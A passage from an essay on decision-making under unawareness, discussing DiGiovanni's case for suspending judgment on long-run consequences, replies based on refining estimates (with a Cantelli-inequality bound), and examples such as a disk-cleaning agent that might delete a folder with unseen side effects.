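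The method identifies features to which the designer has given no tested value. It can't determine whether they are good or bad, so it too works by limiting damage. It also works only if the robot's description of the world distinguishes lava from dirt. If both produce the same readings, the robot won't detect anything new. The agents in CoinRun may have failed in this way. The door-control program is a harder case still, because the folder itself may look ordinary.

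### Indeterminate expected value

The effects of deleting a folder are fairly local, but some people want to choose actions by their total consequences for everyone, however distant. DiGiovanni argues that unawareness leaves them with no grounds for choosing. To prefer action A to action B, they would have to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every consequence, would assign A the higher expected value. They have no basis for expecting this if their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, and DiGiovanni thinks it is too coarse for any pair of actions, because so much depends on developments that nobody understands well, such as what a civilisation with superintelligent AI would do.

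The expected value is then an interval instead of a number. Suppose a policy moves 10 percentage points of probability from a poor future to a good one, and 1 point from the poor future to a terrible one. The good future is between 1 and 100 units better than the poor one, and the terrible future is between 1 and 100 units worse, depending on details nobody can supply. The policy's effect ranges from

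0.1 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.9

to 0.1 × 100 − 0.01 × 1 = 9.99. The probabilities in this example are exact, and the coarse descriptions alone leave it unclear whether the policy does good.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, holds that one action is better than another only if it does better under every reasonable way of filling in such details. Otherwise the two are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. A small bonus would break a tie between equally good actions, but adding 0.1 to the policy above only shifts the range to between −0.8 and 10.09, which still includes both negative and positive values.

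Most of that range is positive, but backing the policy for that reason would require weights for the different ways of filling in the details, and DiGiovanni considers any precise weights arbitrary. DiGiovanni also rejects the argument that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out because nobody knows which are greater. In DiGiovanni's view, not knowing this doesn't make them exactly equal, and finding one new consequence changes what people should expect of those not yet found.

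Critics also say the argument proves too much, because people are never aware of every consequence of eating a sandwich either. DiGiovanni answers that people understand how sandwiches work and have a long record of eating them safely, while efforts to improve the distant future have neither advantage and have often run into considerations that reversed earlier conclusions. The distinction is reasonable but one of degree, and it relies on past surprises to judge how many remain. By the same reasoning, a disk agent can compare deleting and archiving on a server it has managed for years, but may be unable to do so on a server unlike anything it has seen.

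A more constructive reply is that one can act on a best estimate and keep refining it. On this view, much unawareness is unfinished calculation, since a new argument often combines facts that a person already had. Let v be the estimated advantage of A over B, and let R be the total squared change the agent expects from thinking further. If the agent can't predict the direction of its own revisions, R is also the variance of its eventual verdict around v. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits the chance that unlimited thought would reverse the choice:

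P(reversal) ≤ R / (R + v²)

If v is 3, the chance is at most 10 percent when R is 1, but could be as high as 50 percent when R is 9. An agent can estimate R from how much its verdict has moved so far, and think for longer if the verdict keeps changing. The chess program Stockfish similarly spends more time on a position when its preferred move has changed.

In chess, however, every consequence follows from the rules and the position. The door-control program doesn't follow from anything the disk agent knows, so the agent couldn't discover it by thinking longer, and R would leave it out. An estimate can also stabilize at a wrong value, as it did for the agent that considered only rates of 1 and 50 percent. Refinement works best where people discover the mistakes. People who can't get into their building will report it by the next morning, but nobody will report back on effects centuries ahead,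 so an estimate of those effects can stabilize while it is still inaccurate.
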